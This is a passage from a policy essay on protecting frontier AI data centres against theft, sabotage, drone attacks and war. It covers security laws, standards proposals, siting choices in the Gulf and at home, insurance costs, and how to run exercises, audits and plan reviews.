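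Laws on frontier AI cover the protection of model weights only in general terms. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to protecting unreleased weights from theft and tampering, but sets no minimum standard. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Neither law sets a grade like RAND's security levels or specifies how many backups a developer should keep.

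### Proposals and objections

IAPS recommends a security standard for AI data centres that starts with current good practice and later rises to a level that could stop a hostile state. It also recommends public funding for neglected research, a move away from Chinese components, and a system for sharing reports of attacks and near misses. To show why sharing matters, it cites OpenAI, which did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. A government aware of similar breaches elsewhere might have judged differently.

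The American Security Project puts more weight on shared dependence. It calls for minimum standards for the largest AI sites and a permanent body linking the agencies responsible for water, energy, communications and data centres. The body would make a compulsory map of what each site depends on and run joint red-team exercises. This proposal best fits the substation example, because no company could produce the whole map alone.

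The Council on Foreign Relations traces the problem to the size of data centres, their fixed locations and their tightly connected systems, which owners can't easily change. It points out that none of the large cloud companies in the Gulf can reasonably promise customers that the disruptions won't recur. *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (Rajic, CSIS, November 2026) also calls on policymakers to consider protecting the physical sites.

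Cost is the simplest objection to answer. The American Security Project estimates that cyber and physical defences need at least $2 billion in extra spending by 2030, which is 0.4% of the $500 billion or more needed for additional compute. The estimate is very rough because it cites a general guide to data-centre construction prices, but even five times as much would be only 2%.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because a national map of dependencies would show a rival where one strike would stop several companies, and a government database is a tempting target for spies. The agency holding the map could reduce the danger by storing each region's data separately and giving each company only the results for its own sites. But residents want more openness, and the bill that Saxena describes would ban secrecy agreements between developers and public officials. Officials could publish a site's location,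 water use and cost to the public, and keep its single points of failure and the location of its spares confidential.

The strongest objection to public funding is that it would subsidise some of the world's richest companies. In a poll reported in American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), 66% of Americans opposed building more data centres, so they are unlikely to welcome paying to protect them. Protection that a developer wouldn't buy can still be in the public interest. Suppose a shelter costs $10 million and reduces the developer's expected loss by $6 million and everyone else's by $9 million. The shelter is worth building, but the developer won't build it unless someone else contributes at least $4 million.

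The government could pay that $4 million, or it could make the developer pay for the whole shelter as a condition of the site's grid connection. A condition costs taxpayers nothing and gives the developer no reason to understate its losses to get a bigger subsidy, but the developer might build in a country with no such condition. Public money is easier to justify for measures that protect everyone in a region, such as air defence, or for a service that the state has asked a developer to keep running.

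### Choosing where to build

Siting is the only protective measure a developer can't add later. Operators have favoured large, concentrated sites because they are cheaper to run. Stein (2026), in *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure*, argues that companies should also count the likely cost of attacks. Stein is an investor and gives no estimate for data centres.

Suppose one campus costs $50 million a year less to run than two smaller ones, but adds 2 percentage points to the annual chance of an attack that would cost the developer $2 billion and the public $1 billion. The extra expected loss is $40 million a year for the developer and $20 million for the public. The developer saves money by building the single campus, while society as a whole loses $10 million a year. If the government defended the campus for free, the developer would have even more reason to build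 a single site.

Developers face this choice most urgently in the Gulf. The Council on Foreign Relations says the plan for the huge Stargate campus in the UAE, which Iran has threatened by name, is reportedly under review. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the first paper in a series funded by Google's charitable arm, argues that the useful question is which kinds of work belong in which countries. A developer could serve Gulf users from the Gulf and keep its training runs and most sensitive weights elsewhere, since training doesn't have to be near users. Brookings warns that hardening is expensive and may not stop sustained attacks by cheap drones. The host government can promise cheap power and quick permits,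 but no agreement can guarantee a site's physical safety. If enough American compute ended up abroad, Washington might have to commit forces to defend it. According to the American Security Project, no law currently settles what obligations the US government has to a privately owned site in another country.

The cost of insuring Gulf data centres has been rising, which gives owners an outside estimate of the risk. If war cover for a $10 billion site cost 1% of its value a year, the annual premium would be $100 million, enough to build more than 30 transformer shelters at Ukrenergo's average price. Before buying the policy, the developer should ask how much shelters and spares would reduce the premium. An insurance payout also wouldn't shorten a 30-month wait for a transformer. A state that offered cheap war insurance would hide the risk reflected in market premiums and encourage more building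 within missile range.

Building at home avoids most but not all of that risk. Stein points to the gunmen who shot at two substations in North Carolina in 2022 and cut power to about 45,000 customers for several days. In 2025, Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack air bases far from the border. A site deep inside a country therefore still needs protection against small drones, sabotage and insiders.

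Government land could provide some of that protection. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) recommends building on land owned by the US Department of Energy, with security beyond commercial standards and joint research on improving it. The department's nuclear weapons agency has no-drone zones over its sites and is allowed to disable or destroy drones that enter its controlled airspace, according to FedScoop's *NNSA, counter-drone task force create framework for data sharing*. Much of the department's land lies outside that agency's sites, so a developer would have to check whether these powers covered its building.

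There are good arguments against putting data centres on government land. A data centre beside a nuclear facility gives a rival two targets in one place, and a fire or evacuation at either could stop the other. Cheap public land is also a subsidy, and using it lets developers avoid local bans. At least a dozen Democrats have backed bills to keep data centres off public land, and their party takes control of Congress in January 2027. Government land makes most sense for a site doing high-security work for the state, because such a site needs guards and vetted staff anyway. For an ordinary commercial site, the political risk probably outweighs the extra protection.

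The government's ranking is most useful before construction starts, wherever the land is. One of the packages now before Congress would require an evaluation of the combined effects on national security before anyone builds a data centre, according to News India Times' *Virginia Congressman Suhas Subramanyam Introduces National Data Center Plan* (2026). Evaluators could check whether the new site would depend on the same substation as five others, while choosing another substation would still be fairly cheap.

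### Exercises, audits and review dates

Bloomberg Government reports that companies have rarely practised moving their work to another site. In a simple exercise, somebody outside the planning team picks an asset at random from the protection list and declares it destroyed. Staff then restore the function it supports, using only the spares, copies and contracts they already have. If the plan allows one hour to restore the hospital service and the exercise takes six, the developer has learned more than it would from another round of scoring.

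Some exercises need people from outside the company. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* suggests one that combines a credible threat with an unexplained outage at the same site. The police have to assess the threat while firefighters look for hazards and the operator tries to restore service. This tests whether the participants know who can authorise emergency access and how to share information without exposing customers' data. For a site in a region at risk of war, the exercise should also include the electricity company, because its engineers will decide which customers get power first.

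An audit should test equipment as well as paperwork. The auditor could check that the spare transformer fits, restore a file from a backup and call the supplier that promised rented generators. The auditor should not be the firm that designed the plan or sells the shelters. The full findings would have to stay confidential, but the developer could publish the date of the audit, the number of serious faults and how many it has fixed.

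American national planning has fallen behind without firm deadlines. Montgomery says the last completed national plan for protecting infrastructure dates from 2013, and the latest public plan for the communications sector from 2015. CISA has since updated the communications plan, but doesn't appear to have put it where owners can find it. Montgomery wants Congress to require new plans every two years.

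Two years between full reviews is too long for an AI developer, and a yearly review would be more suitable. If the developer's total compute doubles every year, a site that holds 40% of it today will hold 20% after one year and 10% after two, unless the site grows as well. The developer should also repeat the ranking when a training run ends, a large site opens or closes, a war starts within range of its sites, or a rival uses a new weapon.

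Between reviews, several signs suggest that a plan has gone stale:

- The person responsible for an asset has left, and nobody has taken over.
- The crew has used a spare and not ordered another.
- Other work has filled the backup site.
- The list still includes chips that the developer has sold.
- A supplier's quotation is more than six months old.

A review that changes nothing in a year when compute has doubled is also suspicious, and someone outside the team should repeat it.
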